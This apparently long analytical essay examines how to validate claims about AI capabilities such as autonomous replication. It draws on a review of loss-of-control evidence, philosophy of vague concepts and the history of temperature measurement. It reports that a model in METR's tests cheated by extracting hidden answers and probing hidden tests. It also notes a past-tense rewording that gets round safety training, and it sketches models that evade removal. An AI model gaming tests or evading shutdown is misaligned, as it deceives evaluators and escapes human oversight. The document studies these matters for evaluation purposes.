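Salaudeen and colleagues grade the evidence for each claim as "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and call these grades subjective. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief by four of the same authors, reduces the method to three questions: what is someone claiming, what did they test, and do the two match?

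The approach works well for replication benchmarks. Suppose a model succeeds at 60 percent of the tasks in RepliBench. Claiming that it would do about as well on similar tasks requires little further evidence. Claiming that it could rent a real server and install a model there requires evidence that success at simplified tasks predicts success at real ones, and claiming that it could replicate autonomously requires far more evidence. A reviewer can reject this last claim without rejecting the benchmark.

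Salaudeen and colleagues consider it vital that claims about abstract attributes rest on what Cronbach and Meehl called a *nomological network*, a map of how an attribute relates to other attributes and to things people can observe. They say that AI evaluation lacks such networks. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) proposes a way to build one. The evaluator describes the capability as a weighted set of tasks, states how it should relate to other capabilities, writes a benchmark for each task and checks whether the scores fit. If they don't, the evaluator revises either the network or the benchmarks. For replication, the evaluator might expect a strong relation to skill at running servers and a weak one to knowledge of history.

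How strong the evidence must be also depends on how it will be used. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend that decision-makers decide in advance how much risk they will accept, and that they demand independent replication when a mistaken claim could do serious harm. The same evidence might therefore justify using a model for puzzle games but not for medical triage.

### Rating 19 studies of loss of control

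In October 2026, Uuk and colleagues published a review that turns this approach into a scoring system. They assessed how good the evidence is that AI systems have eight properties that could help them escape human control, including autonomous replication, persuasion and strategic deception. They chose 19 studies, some of which concerned more than one property, so they had 25 study–property pairs to rate.

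Three authors rated each pair on construct, content and external validity, using the same three grades as Salaudeen and colleagues. They left out criterion validity because these properties have no trusted indicator, and consequential validity because they were judging claims, not the uses of tests. Among other things, they asked whether the test could be measuring some other attribute, whether it missed important parts of the property, and whether the model might have recognised that it was being tested. The majority grade was final.

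The next step was to combine the three grades into a verdict on each study:

1. If any grade is "insufficient", the study's evidence is *speculative*.
2. If at least two grades are "reasonable" and none is "insufficient", the study makes the property *highly plausible* or *highly implausible*, depending on which way its results point.
3. Otherwise, the study makes the property *weakly plausible* or *weakly implausible*.

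A property's rating depends on the ratings of its studies. A property is highly plausible if at least one study is rated highly plausible and none is rated implausible. It is weakly plausible if that is the strongest rating any study receives and most of the evidence supports plausibility. The same rules apply to implausibility. A property is speculative if all its studies are speculative or if they conflict in roughly equal numbers.

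"Plausible" here describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. Six of the eight properties were rated weakly plausible. Situational awareness, a model's ability to know and use facts about itself and its circumstances, was rated weakly implausible, and autonomous replication was rated speculative.

### The verdict on autonomous replication

The conclusion about replication is based on two studies, the copying experiment by Pan and colleagues and the 2025 paper by Black and colleagues that introduced RepliBench.

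| | Pan and colleagues | Black and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Construct validity | Reasonable | Reasonable |
| Content validity | Caution | Caution |
| External validity | Caution | Caution |
| Direction of evidence | For | Against |
| Verdict on the study | Weakly plausible | Weakly implausible |

Replication was rated speculative under the rules because it had one study on each side. Uuk and colleagues explain that the rating reflects this conflict rather than poor validity, but readers can't tell this from the label. Goal misgeneralisation, in which a model pursues an unintended goal that happened to work in training, was rated weakly plausible based on a single study with three "caution" grades. Replication got the weaker label even though both of its studies had better grades.

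The two studies may not conflict. Pan and colleagues tested only the copying, while RepliBench also covers earlier stages, so a system could do well on one and badly on the other. Uuk and colleagues themselves call the studies complementary. Ulurmak and Kurban avoided this problem in their survey by comparing studies instead of counting votes. They asked whether the studies had tested the same thing under comparable conditions, and which differences in method might explain a disagreement. For replication, this approach gives a more useful answer than "speculative", namely that the systems could copy themselves when given access to a machine, but the evidence that they could complete the other stages was much weaker.

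The rules also treat positive and negative results alike. A single validity grade for both is too coarse, because a test can be sufficient without being necessary, or the reverse. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend starting from the claim, which would mean grading "this system can replicate" and "this system cannot replicate" separately.

The evidence was also out of date by the time the review appeared. Uuk and colleagues searched for studies only up to August 2025, so they did not rate the later hacking and copying experiment by Air and colleagues. If they had rated it as weakly plausible evidence, the count would have been two to one. The rules don't specify whether that is a clear majority or still a conflict.

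### How far the raters agreed

All three raters gave the same grade in 60 percent of the 75 cases, and two of the three agreed in nearly all the rest. Much of this agreement could be due to chance, because 78.7 percent of the individual grades were "caution". Any two raters agreed about 73 percent of the time on average, compared with about 64 percent if they had assigned the same mix of grades at random. Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance, was only 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Uuk and colleagues point out that kappa tends to be low when one grade dominates, and that another measure designed for such cases gave 0.67.

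The grades do little to distinguish the studies. On both content and external validity, 24 of the 25 pairs received a final grade of "caution", so differences between the verdicts came mostly from construct validity and the direction of the results. Part of the reason for the similar grades is that high external validity may be unattainable for the most dangerous properties, which nobody can safely test under real conditions.

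The raters also shared some of their information. They asked language models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, to list possible validity problems in each study, and used the lists to refine analyses they had already made. The models gave no grades, and the raters scored independently. But Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that they had no strict procedure for keeping the lists separate from the scoring. If a list left out a serious flaw, all three raters may have been more likely to overlook it, and their agreement would be weaker evidence that the grade was right.

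The choice of studies was also a matter of judgement. Uuk and colleagues prioritised influential work and accept that this probably favours striking positive results, but they reply that the evidence was still weak. This is a good answer for the review as a whole, but not for replication, where adding or removing a single study could change the conclusion.

No one can check whether the rules for combining grades give the right answers, because that would require an independent standard for how plausible loss of control is. Uuk and colleagues present the rules as a procedure that others can inspect and change.

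### What happens when the grades change

Uuk and colleagues worked out what a stricter and a more generous rater might have concluded, to see how much their results depended on their own strictness. For example, if a study tested only one family of models, the strict rater would rate its external validity "insufficient", while the generous one might rate it "caution".

Under strict grading, six of the eight properties became speculative, situational awareness was highly implausible, and only strategic deception remained weakly plausible. Under generous grading, strategic deception and agency (the ability to pursue goals independently) became highly plausible, and the other six were weakly plausible. Situational awareness changed the most between the two gradings.

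Replication stayed "speculative" under strict grading and became "weakly plausible" under generous grading. The second result is odd, because if a generous rater raised the grades of both replication studies equally, the studies would still support opposite conclusions and the rules would still return "speculative". The rater has to be more generous to Pan and colleagues than to Black and colleagues to reach "weakly plausible".

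The verdict on replication would have changed if one rater had graded one study differently. One of the three raters marked content validity as "insufficient" for both studies, but was outvoted by the other two. If one of those two had also marked it "insufficient" for RepliBench alone, Black and colleagues' evidence would have become speculative and replication would have been weakly plausible. The same change for Pan and colleagues' study alone would have made replication weakly implausible.

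There was a reason to change the rating of RepliBench, because the raters' instructions illustrate "insufficient" content validity with a test of autonomous replication through isolated subtasks that are never combined, which seems to describe RepliBench rather well. Uuk and colleagues varied only how strict the raters were and left other ways of combining the grades for future work.

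## Theoretical limits: vague concepts and changes of meaning

Even if reviewers knew exactly what a model would do on any server, with any budget and against any opponent, they might still disagree about whether to call its behaviour autonomous replication. The term has no exact boundary, so an evaluator has to choose one, and others can only ask whether that choice is sensible.

### Borderline cases

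A concept is *vague* if it has borderline cases, which people hesitate to classify even when they know all the relevant facts. Autonomous replication has them in at least three respects:

- **Number of copies.** Pan and colleagues required one running copy, while Wijk's threshold requires going from one copy to a few. A system that has made two copies but can't make a third is hard to classify.
- **Human help.** A system doesn't replicate autonomously if an engineer installs every copy. It probably does if the only person involved is a clerk who approves its application for a server, as she would approve anyone's. It is less clear what to say if someone passes an identity check on its behalf.
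- **Survival.** A copy that crashes after one second hardly counts, and one that runs for a year clearly does. Few people would have a firm opinion about one that runs for an afternoon.

If a copy that runs for 30 days counts, one that runs for a second less should count too. But repeating that step 2,592,000 times leads to the conclusion that a copy that never ran also counts. Philosophers call this the *sorites paradox*. Ladha and colleagues recount that the philosopher Michael Dummett raised the same difficulty for feasible numbers. If n is feasible, n + 1 seems feasible too, but not every number can be feasible.

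Setting a cutoff ends arguments about whether a vague term applies. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, give the example of agreeing to call a man tall if his height is at least 1.835 metres. Nobody would think this figure was a discovery about tallness. A benchmark's scoring rule sets a similar cutoff for replication, but readers who see only the score may not know that someone chose the cutoff.

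### Exact versions that agree on the clear cases

Suppose evaluators agree that a system can replicate if it makes 100 copies of itself without human help and they all run for a year, and that a chatbot unable to run any program cannot. They consider two cutoffs for each of three criteria: at least two copies or at least five, at most an hour of human help or none, and survival for seven days or 30. This gives eight exact definitions, all of which classify the two agreed cases correctly but differ on the following invented systems.

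| System | Copies | Human help | Survival | Definitions met |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3 | 10 minutes | 10 days | 1 of 8 |
| B | 20 | None | 10 days | 4 of 8 |
| C | 4 | None | 60 days | 4 of 8 |

Testing additional clear cases wouldn't help to choose among the definitions, because they all agree on the clear cases. The philosopher Kit Fine proposed in 1975 that a statement involving a vague concept is definitely true if it is true under every acceptable way of making the concept exact. On this view, it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that system B can replicate.

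Some comparisons are still definite. B meets every definition that A meets, so B is at least as good a replicator as A whichever definition one prefers. B and C can't be ranked this way, because B makes more copies but C's copies last longer. An evaluator could therefore report which definitions a system meets instead of giving a single verdict. Some vagueness would remain, because people may also disagree about whether a particular definition, such as one that requires survival for 90 days, is acceptable.

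Sometimes the exact versions belong to different concepts. Chen explains that Carnap found the participants in the dispute over the definition of probability had two concepts in mind. One was how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis, and the other was how often something happens in the long run. He thought no broader concept covered both. "Replication" may similarly combine the ability to copy oneself with the ability to survive attempts at removal, and a single score for both would be hard to interpret.

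### Three figures for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the *50% time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The time horizon is the length of software task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long the task would take a person, not how long the model can keep running (eWEEK, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). The test had over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

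METR detected more cheating by the model than by any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. It also put exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out about a task's hidden tests. The estimate depended on whether a model that gets the right output in these ways counts as having completed the task.

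| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

All three figures come from the same runs, and the highest is at least 24 times the lowest. To see how the treatment of cheating can matter so much, suppose a model makes 20 attempts at ten-hour tasks, with 8 honest successes, 4 honest failures and 8 cheating attempts. Its success rate is 40 percent if cheating counts as failure, 67 percent if the evaluator discards the cheating attempts (8 of 12), and 80 percent if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which success falls to 50 percent, so it is below ten hours if cheating counts as failure and above ten hours under the other two rules. If the test has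 few longer tasks, the evaluator has to guess how far above ten hours it is.

METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several informative long tasks, which helps explain the very wide interval around the 71-hour figure. More long tasks would narrow the intervals but wouldn't settle which rule to use.

METR's standard rule of counting cheating attempts as failures is sensible for measuring whether the model can do the software work, since copying an answer doesn't show that it can. But the rule may underestimate the model's skill, because the model might have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly. Discarding the attempts avoids assuming that it would have failed, but could overestimate its skill if it cheats mainly on tasks it can't solve honestly.

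How exploits should be treated also depends on the danger being assessed. METR cited a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes when it judged that an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, posed little risk of "rogue replication". A task's rules wouldn't constrain a system that was spreading, so an exploit that got it a server would be part of the capability. Reading a hidden answer wouldn't help the system run a server. An evaluator worried about replication would therefore need to separate exploits that would work outside the test from those that only improve the score, and none of the three rules does this.

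Some decisions wouldn't depend on the choice. All three estimates are above a threshold of 8 hours, although the lowest interval extends below it. With a threshold of 50 hours, the choice would matter, because only the strict estimate would fall below it. The choice may also change how models rank. Transformer notes that 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, whereas 270 hours would be far above the scores usually given for either.

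METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in capabilities. This is reasonable when one measurement fails, but the reasoning is weakest for a model that departs sharply from the trend.

### Open texture

Evaluators can choose cutoffs for the cases they have thought of, but cutoffs can't remove what the philosopher Friedrich Waismann called *open texture* in 1945. A concept has open texture if a case could arise that neither its established use nor the facts would settle. Waismann's example was a cat next door that grew to a gigantic size or came back to life after dying. People have never needed to decide whether such a creature would be a cat.

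Shapiro and Roberts observe that these gaps can appear when something speakers took for granted turns out to be false. For example, "mother" seemed definite as long as the woman who produced the egg also carried the child. Once medicine could separate the two roles, the old use of the word no longer settled who the mother was.

The concept of replication is based on the assumptions that there is one program and that its copies resemble it. AI systems can violate both. A model might train a smaller successor with a different design and the same goals, then delete itself. Another might divide its weights among 15 machines, so that no machine has a full copy but the model keeps running. Choosing a minimum survival time could settle borderline cases, such as a copy that runs for an afternoon, but it wouldn't help to classify these two.

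A fixed benchmark can hide the problem, because its scoring rule produces a result for any system. If the rule compares the copied files with the originals, the model that trains a successor fails. Reporting that this model can't replicate would be a mistake, since nobody had considered whether successors count. Because new designs keep appearing, an evaluator can't validate a benchmark once and assume it will still fit the concept.

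The remedy is fairly easy once a new case has appeared. Shapiro and Roberts say people can decide the case, let the word have different meanings in different contexts, or invent new terms, such as "gestational mother". Evaluators could report separate results for self-copying, installing other models and training successors. A company's safety policy can't list new cases in advance, but it could state who will decide them and what harm those people should consider.

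### Computability before it had a definition

Waismann thought that mathematical concepts had no open texture. Shapiro disagrees. He argues in *Computability, Proof, and Open-Texture* (2006), and again in *Semantic indeterminacy, concept sharpening, and set theories* (2025), that even computability had it in the early 1930s. If he is right, formalising computability helped to create the boundary that the Church-Turing thesis describes, rather than just recording one that already existed.

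Shapiro thinks the concept of computability did not at first settle whether a computable function has to be practical to compute. An Ackermann function grows so fast that no physical computer could calculate its value for the pair (5, 5). Logicians now call it computable because a person with unlimited time and paper could work it out, but Shapiro points to some early critics of the thesis who denied that such functions were computable.

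Functions with no value for some inputs raise a different problem. One such function gives 1 for every program that eventually stops and has no value for a program that runs forever. It is computable on the standard definition, because an algorithm can run the program and answer 1 if it stops. The philosophers Alex Oliver and Timothy Smiley object that an algorithm should also report when there is no value. No algorithm can do that for this function, since it would have to recognise every program that never stops. Their definition and the standard one agree about every function that always has a value, and earlier usage of "computable" doesn't show which is right about functions that sometimes have none.

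Mathematicians kept the standard definition because it was fruitful. It lets them use an effective method to list all the computable functions, including those with missing values. No effective method can list all and only the computable functions that always have a value. If one could, mathematicians could take the nth function's value at n, add 1, and so compute a function that always has a value but differs from every function on the list. When values can be missing, the new function may already be on the list, because it may have no value at the number that marks its own position.

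Shapiro draws a similar lesson from the history of the polyhedron, a solid with flat faces. Leonhard Euler conjectured that the number of corners minus edges plus faces is always 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a square picture frame gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. Some mathematicians replied that the frame wasn't a polyhedron, while others restricted the theorem or looked for a more general one. In the philosopher Imre Lakatos's retelling, a class also considers defining a polyhedron as any figure for which the original proof works, but quickly rejects the idea. An evaluator who defines replication as whatever the replication benchmark measures would be adopting much the same kind of definition.

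Once a vague concept has an exact definition, evaluators can ask whether the definition still serves the purposes people had for the old concept. This is more useful than asking whether the word still means the same. Waismann asked the latter about "time", a word people used before they had clocks, and concluded that "means the same" is too blurred an expression to allow a definite answer. The same problem arises in asking whether "computable" still means what it meant in 1930.

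### Strawson's objection and Carnap's reply

The philosopher P. F. Strawson doubted that explication could solve philosophical problems. In 1963 he wrote that using exact scientific concepts to answer questions about everyday ones serves "to change the subject". He compared it to giving a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart.

Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, reconstructs the argument behind this remark with an example. A plate feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. The plate can't be both, and neither person seems mistaken, so it seems to follow that it is neither. Replacing "warm" with temperature, defined using thermometers, removes the puzzle, because a person can be wrong about a plate's temperature. But this doesn't explain what was wrong with the reasoning about warmth. Strawson accepted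 that an exact concept closer to the ordinary one might help, but he thought the useful part would then be the explanation of how the two concepts differ.

Carnap replied that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, handy for many jobs but too crude for some. Nobody accuses a bacteriologist of evading the problem of using a pocketknife correctly because she cuts her samples with a microtome, a precision slicing instrument. In *Explication Defended*, Maher (2007) finds this reply inadequate because the bacteriologist's problem was never about the pocketknife, whereas someone who wants to understand an ordinary concept is asking about ordinary language itself.

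Maher offers a better defence, which also describes what a replication benchmark can do. To find out whether a sentence in ordinary language is true, one writes an exact counterpart and tests that instead. This helps in three ways:

1. Writing the exact sentence often shows that the original was incomplete. "This model can replicate" leaves out what money and access it starts with.
2. If the exact and ordinary concepts have agreed in other cases, that is some reason to expect them to agree in this one.
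3. One can translate the argument back into ordinary terms and see whether it still makes sense. A log that shows how a model obtained a server and repaired its copy can persuade someone who has never seen the scoring rule.

Pinder points out that this defence works only while both concepts remain in use, because it compares them. Astronomers could replace the everyday concept of a planet in their own work without losing anything they needed, since they wanted a principled classification rather than an answer to a puzzle about the old word. But if an evaluator has promised to find out whether a model can replicate and then replaces the old concept completely, she can no longer check whether she has kept her promise.

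### Judging a definition by the harm

Suppose a company promises to withhold any model that can replicate autonomously, because it fears copies that nobody can shut down. It considers two definitions of autonomous replication. Under the *copying definition*, the model has to make, without human help, a copy that runs for an hour. Under the *survival definition*, the model has to keep copies running for 30 days while a skilled team tries to remove them, but it may hire people.

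A model that can copy itself only onto an unprotected machine, where anyone could switch it off, meets the copying definition but not the survival definition. The reverse is true of a model that pays a contractor to pass identity checks and then evades every attempt to remove it. The copying definition fits the word "autonomous" better, but the survival definition better describes what people fear.

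Carnap's approach lets the company choose the survival definition even though it departs from ordinary usage. Strawson's objection applies to the copying definition, which would give an exact answer to a question that wasn't the company's main concern. Their views are easier to reconcile here than in their original dispute because the company wants to prevent a harm and doesn't care about the ordinary meaning of "replication" for its own sake.

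Usefulness is too loose a standard until someone specifies the purpose. A definition that hardly ever blocks a release, for example, would be useful to a company that wants to sell its model. Carnap's requirement of fruitfulness favours concepts that support general laws, but such concepts may not help evaluators assess danger. The speed at which a model copies files might follow very regular laws without indicating whether the copies would survive.

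In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) define AI safety by asking which concept would best serve its purpose, and they argue for one that covers all research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI systems. They also distinguish the *manifest* concept, which people believe they are applying, from the *operative* concept, which determines how they classify cases. For example, a company might believe that "replication" means producing copies that resist shutdown, while its evaluators count a model as replicating if its copy answers a greeting. Reviewers can find this mismatch by comparing the safety policy with the scoring rule.

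Carnap's view that an explication is not strictly right or wrong therefore applies to only part of the evaluator's work. As Maher explains, a stipulated definition can't be wrong, but it can fail as a replacement for the old concept. Once the company has said what harm it fears, it is largely a factual question whether models that could cause that harm would pass the test. If a model fails the test and then keeps copies of itself running despite determined opponents, the company can't defend the test by saying that definitions are a matter of choice.

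A company could use the same freedom to adopt a narrower definition after a model had crossed the threshold. It should therefore choose the definition before testing and publish the results under any serious alternative definitions, much as METR kept its standard rule for cheating and also reported the other two figures.

### Concepts sharper than their first users knew

A concept may also have a definite boundary that nobody has found yet. People used the word "gold" for centuries before chemists defined it by atomic number. On a view associated with Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke, the early users were already referring to that element, and scientists later discovered what set it apart. Waismann had used gold as an example of open texture, imagining a metal that passed every chemical test but gave off a new kind of radiation. Shapiro and Roberts don't take a side on whether such boundaries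 exist in nature, but they allow that the modern definition of gold may be correct.

Computability is the best case for this view among concepts that people have formalised. The agreement between Church's and Turing's independent definitions is easier to explain if "computable in principle" was already definite for functions that always have a value. Shapiro's examples concern practical limits and missing values, so both sides may be partly right, and before 1936 the concept could have been definite for those functions but unsettled in other cases. Some questions are still unsettled, since Boker and Dershowitz find several interpretations of the thesis to organise in *What is the Church-Turing Thesis?*

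A formal definition might even draw a concept's boundary correctly without explaining the concept. In *Church's Thesis and the Conceptual Analysis of Computability*, Rescorla (2007) accepts the thesis but argues that analyses of computability in terms of Turing machines are circular. Turing machines work on symbols, so using them to compute with numbers requires a code that links the two. With a strange enough code, a trivial machine could solve an otherwise unsolvable problem. For instance, if programs that stop had code names of even length and all others had names of odd length, a machine could tell whether a program stops by checking the length of its name. To exclude such codes, the analysis has to require that the code be computable, which uses the concept it was meant to define.

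This would encourage evaluators, who need correct classifications more than a perfect analysis. But logicians can support their classifications with proofs, and evaluators have nothing comparable for language models. *Open Texture and Mathematics* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2021) connects mathematics' resistance to open texture with proof and rigour.

Replication might nevertheless have one fairly sharp boundary, similar to one used in the study of epidemics. It depends on R, the average number of further working copies that each copy makes before someone removes it. If R is below 1, the population eventually dies out, and if R is above 1, it can keep growing. After 20 generations, ten copies would become about one on average at R = 0.9, and about 67 at R = 1.1. The cutoff of 1 isn't arbitrary, and it bears directly on the fear that people won't be able to get rid of the copies.

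However, R depends on the model's surroundings as well as the model. Cheaper servers or slower defenders could raise it from 0.9 to 1.1 without any change to the weights, so an evaluator would have to state the conditions and measure R again when they changed. She would still have to decide whether a retrained successor counts as a copy.

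## Theoretical limits: measuring without an independent standard

After a company defines autonomous replication, it still has to find out whether its benchmark identifies the models that can do it. People usually check a new measuring instrument against one they already trust, which isn't possible for the first instrument of its kind.

Physicists had this problem with temperature. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the philosopher Hasok Chang's 2004 book of the same name, divides it into four steps:

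1. Someone wants to measure a quantity X, such as temperature.
2. Nobody can observe X directly, so they infer it from something they can observe, Y, such as the height of a column of mercury.
3. The inference needs a law, X = f(Y), which gives the temperature for each height.
4. To test the law, they would have to know both X and Y, but they can't find out X without the law.

The choice of law makes a large difference. Suppose someone takes three thermometers, one filled with mercury, one with alcohol and one with water. They mark 0 on each in freezing water and 100 in boiling water, then divide the space between the marks evenly. When all three are placed in water and the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol thermometer reads 44 and the water thermometer reads 26. At most one is right, and no fourth instrument can show which. For a benchmark, X is the model's capability and Y is its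 score.

### How physicists chose a thermometer

Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, describes how people began measuring temperature without a trusted instrument, relying on their own sensations of hot and cold. They noticed that fluids expand when things feel hotter, and built *thermoscopes*, which show which of two things is hotter without giving a number. People then used thermoscopes to correct the sensations that had first given them a reason to trust the instruments. For example, a cave feels warmer in winter than in summer, but a thermoscope shows the opposite.

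In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to find the best thermometer fluid by mixing hot and cold water. On his 80-degree scale, equal amounts of water at 0 and 80 degrees should settle at 40, so a good thermometer should read 40 in the mixture. Mercury came closest at 38.6, while alcohol read 33.7 and water 19.2. But De Luc had assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree it warms. John Dalton disputed this in 1808, and settling the dispute would have required a thermometer that both of them trusted.

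In 1847, Victor Regnault published a test of thermometers that needed hardly any theory of heat. If a type of thermometer gives true temperatures, all thermometers of that type must at least agree with each other. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When an air thermometer read 350 degrees, two mercury thermometers made from different glass read 354 and 360.5. Two air thermometers containing air at different densities agreed to within 0.3 degrees up to about 340 degrees. Regnault still used a mercury thermometer inside his air thermometer to correct for the air in its thin connecting tubes, but the tubes held so little air that the mercury's errors hardly mattered.

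Regnault's test could reject a type of thermometer but could not prove that one was accurate. Several types might have passed and still disagreed with each other, or every type might have failed.

### Correcting a measure in rounds

Chang calls this process *epistemic iteration*. People provisionally accept an imperfect measure and use what they learn from it to improve it. He illustrates this with a problem Fahrenheit had in measuring the temperature of a mixture of two fluids. The vessel warms or cools the mixture unless it starts at the mixture's final temperature, which is what the experimenter is trying to find out. Chang's solution is to start with the vessel at a temperature halfway between those of the two fluids, measure the mixture, bring the vessel to the measured temperature and repeat.

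Suppose the fluids alone would settle at 60 degrees, and the vessel's starting temperature contributes a fifth of the result. A vessel that starts at 50 gives a reading of 58 (0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 50). Starting the vessel at 58 gives 59.6, and starting it at 59.6 gives 59.92, so the experimenter gets close to 60 without knowing that value in advance.

Iteration doesn't always work. The NYU notes compare it to Newton's method for solving equations, which improves a guess step by step but may never reach a solution if the first guess is bad. Chang also thinks scientists have to judge their progress by standards such as consistency, scope and simplicity, because they have no separate access to the truth and so can't tell how close they have come to it.

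Isaac thinks this concedes too much. In the early twentieth century, physicists measured Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance, in several unrelated ways. Jean Perrin studied the random jiggling of particles in a fluid. Robert Millikan measured the charge on oil drops and treated that jiggling as a nuisance. Others used the blue of the sky. These methods relied on different theories but gave about the same number, and Isaac concludes that the physicists had gained knowledge of a real feature of the world.

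Evaluators can't yet claim anything similar for dangerous capabilities. Isaac's argument applies to methods that assign numbers on a scale where the differences between numbers are meaningful, but a pass mark only sorts models into two groups. The replication tests described earlier also leave out several of the same things, so agreement between them would be weaker evidence than the agreement between Perrin's and Millikan's results.

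### What carries over to AI models

Regnault's test carries over best to capability benchmarks. An evaluator can build two versions of a replication benchmark, with different hosting companies and software but the same intended difficulty, and give both to the same models. If many models pass one version and fail the other, benchmarks of that type are unreliable, however one defines replication. The test doesn't require an agreed example of a model with the capability, which evaluators lack for the most feared capabilities.

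Self-correction also works for capability benchmarks, because a flawed test can help reveal its own flaws. Chang remarks that he can see the scratches on his glasses while wearing them. Similarly, METR learned from its own test runs that GPT-5.6 Sol was cheating, and could then report how the cheating affected the score.

Thermometer makers needed *fixed points*, events that always happen at the same temperature, such as water freezing or boiling, and they had to make sure the points really were fixed. Equivalents are harder to find for AI capabilities. An evaluator could store an openly available model and test it again years later, but even with the same weights, the best performance people could get from it might rise as they found better scaffolding. Developers of closed models can withdraw them altogether.

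Human performance may be a better anchor. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) contrasts METR's time horizon, which is measured in human working time, with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score that has no outside unit. The index can cover more tests, but its values are harder to interpret. Using human time as the measure still requires a law that relates it to difficulty for models. A model might read log files in a minute that would take a person a day, but fail a short task that requires using a mouse.

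The largest difference is how quickly AI models change. Mercury expanded in the same way throughout the seventy-five years between De Luc's experiments and Regnault's, but AI developers release new models every few months. Some corrections still apply to new models, such as repairing a scoring program that gives points to an empty answer. But if an evaluator learns that models scoring 40 percent usually fail on real servers, that finding may not hold for the next generation, which may reach 40 percent with different strengths. The evaluator will have to establish the relation between score and capability again. Mistakes are also more serious in AI evaluation, because a developer can't recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded its weights.

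### Letting the test define the concept

Operationalism offers a way out of the circle. The physicist Percy Bridgman created pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had before. Every known gauge broke down at these pressures, so he had to invent new measures with nothing to check them against. In 1927 he wrote that a concept "is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Operationalism*, 2009). On this view, length measured with a ruler and length measured with light are strictly two concepts, though scientists may use one name for both as long as the procedures give the same results wherever both can be used.

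The philosopher Donald Gillies points out that defining a concept by the method used to measure it makes every measurement method automatically valid. If "can replicate autonomously" means "passes these ten tasks", then the systems that pass are by definition the ones that can replicate autonomously, and the evaluator doesn't have to show that the tasks measure that capability.

The score then loses its importance too. A regulator who hears that a model can't replicate itself will conclude that it is unlikely to spread beyond anyone's control. That conclusion doesn't follow if the statement means only that the model failed ten tasks. The regulator would still have to ask whether models that fail the ten tasks might spread, which is the original validation problem.

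Operationalism also prevents tests from supporting each other. The philosopher Carl Hempel objected that it would break science into endless separate concepts. Five replication tests would define five capabilities, and a result on one could neither confirm nor contradict a result on another. Agreement between tests matters only if something connects them. *Operationism again* illustrates this with a thermometer in the mouth and a tape measure around the belly that both read 37, a match that supports neither reading.

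Bridgman later admitted that "synonymous" had gone too far, and psychologists kept operational definitions as provisional tools. His rule about overlapping ranges is still useful to evaluators. When models start to score near 100 percent on a benchmark, evaluators often replace it with a harder one under the same name, though the new one may measure something different. Before replacing it, they should give both benchmarks to some of the same models, including weaker ones, and check that the results are consistent.

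### Capabilities as dispositions

Even a benchmark that has passed all these checks consists of a finite number of trials, and a capability concerns what a system would do in situations nobody has tried. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, call capabilities *dispositions*, properties that consist in how something would behave under certain conditions. A wine glass standing safely on a shelf is fragile because it would break if someone struck it hard enough. Harding and Sharadin's account of capability has a similar form.

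Any set of trials fits many different dispositions. Suppose a model copies itself in 50 out of 50 runs. It might succeed on any ordinary server, or only on servers with the operating system used in the test, or only while nobody deletes its files. Another 50 runs of the same kind wouldn't distinguish these possibilities. The evaluator could test each one, but would always leave some condition untested.

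Small differences in test conditions can change how a model responds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that putting a harmful request in the past tense can get around a model's safety training, so refusals of the original wording did not reliably predict what the model would do. Jo and Wilson add that benchmarks typically give each question in a single wording. The effects of wording are systematic, so they may not cancel out over many questions as random errors would.

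Behaviour still provides some evidence. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) derives mathematical bounds on what an agent might do in a new environment from what it has done in a familiar one. The bounds hold whatever the agent's internal design, as long as some causal model of the world can represent its behaviour. An evaluator who makes such assumptions can therefore rule out some possibilities, but more than one will usually remain.

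### Measuring how success changes with conditions

Voudouris and colleagues think evaluators should measure how success depends on the situation instead of reporting a single average. They compare the average to a temperature reading taken with eight crude indicators, including a piece of chocolate, two people's hands and several unlabelled tubes of liquid. If five of the eight react to a cup of tea, the tea's temperature is "62.5%". Hotter tea would usually score higher, but the figure depends on which indicators someone happened to have.

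They propose to estimate

p(v | π, θ),

the probability of a behaviour v, given the relevant features of the situation, π, and the system's own hidden properties, θ. This takes four steps:

1. **Define the subject.** The evaluator specifies whether the claim is about the bare model, the model with its tools or the whole product.
2. **Form a hypothesis about causes.** For arithmetic, success might depend on the number of steps, the length of the numbers and how often one has to carry a digit.
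3. **Measure those features independently.** The evaluator decides how demanding each task is before any system attempts it.
4. **Vary the features and record the results.** The outcome is a curve, or a surface if several features vary.

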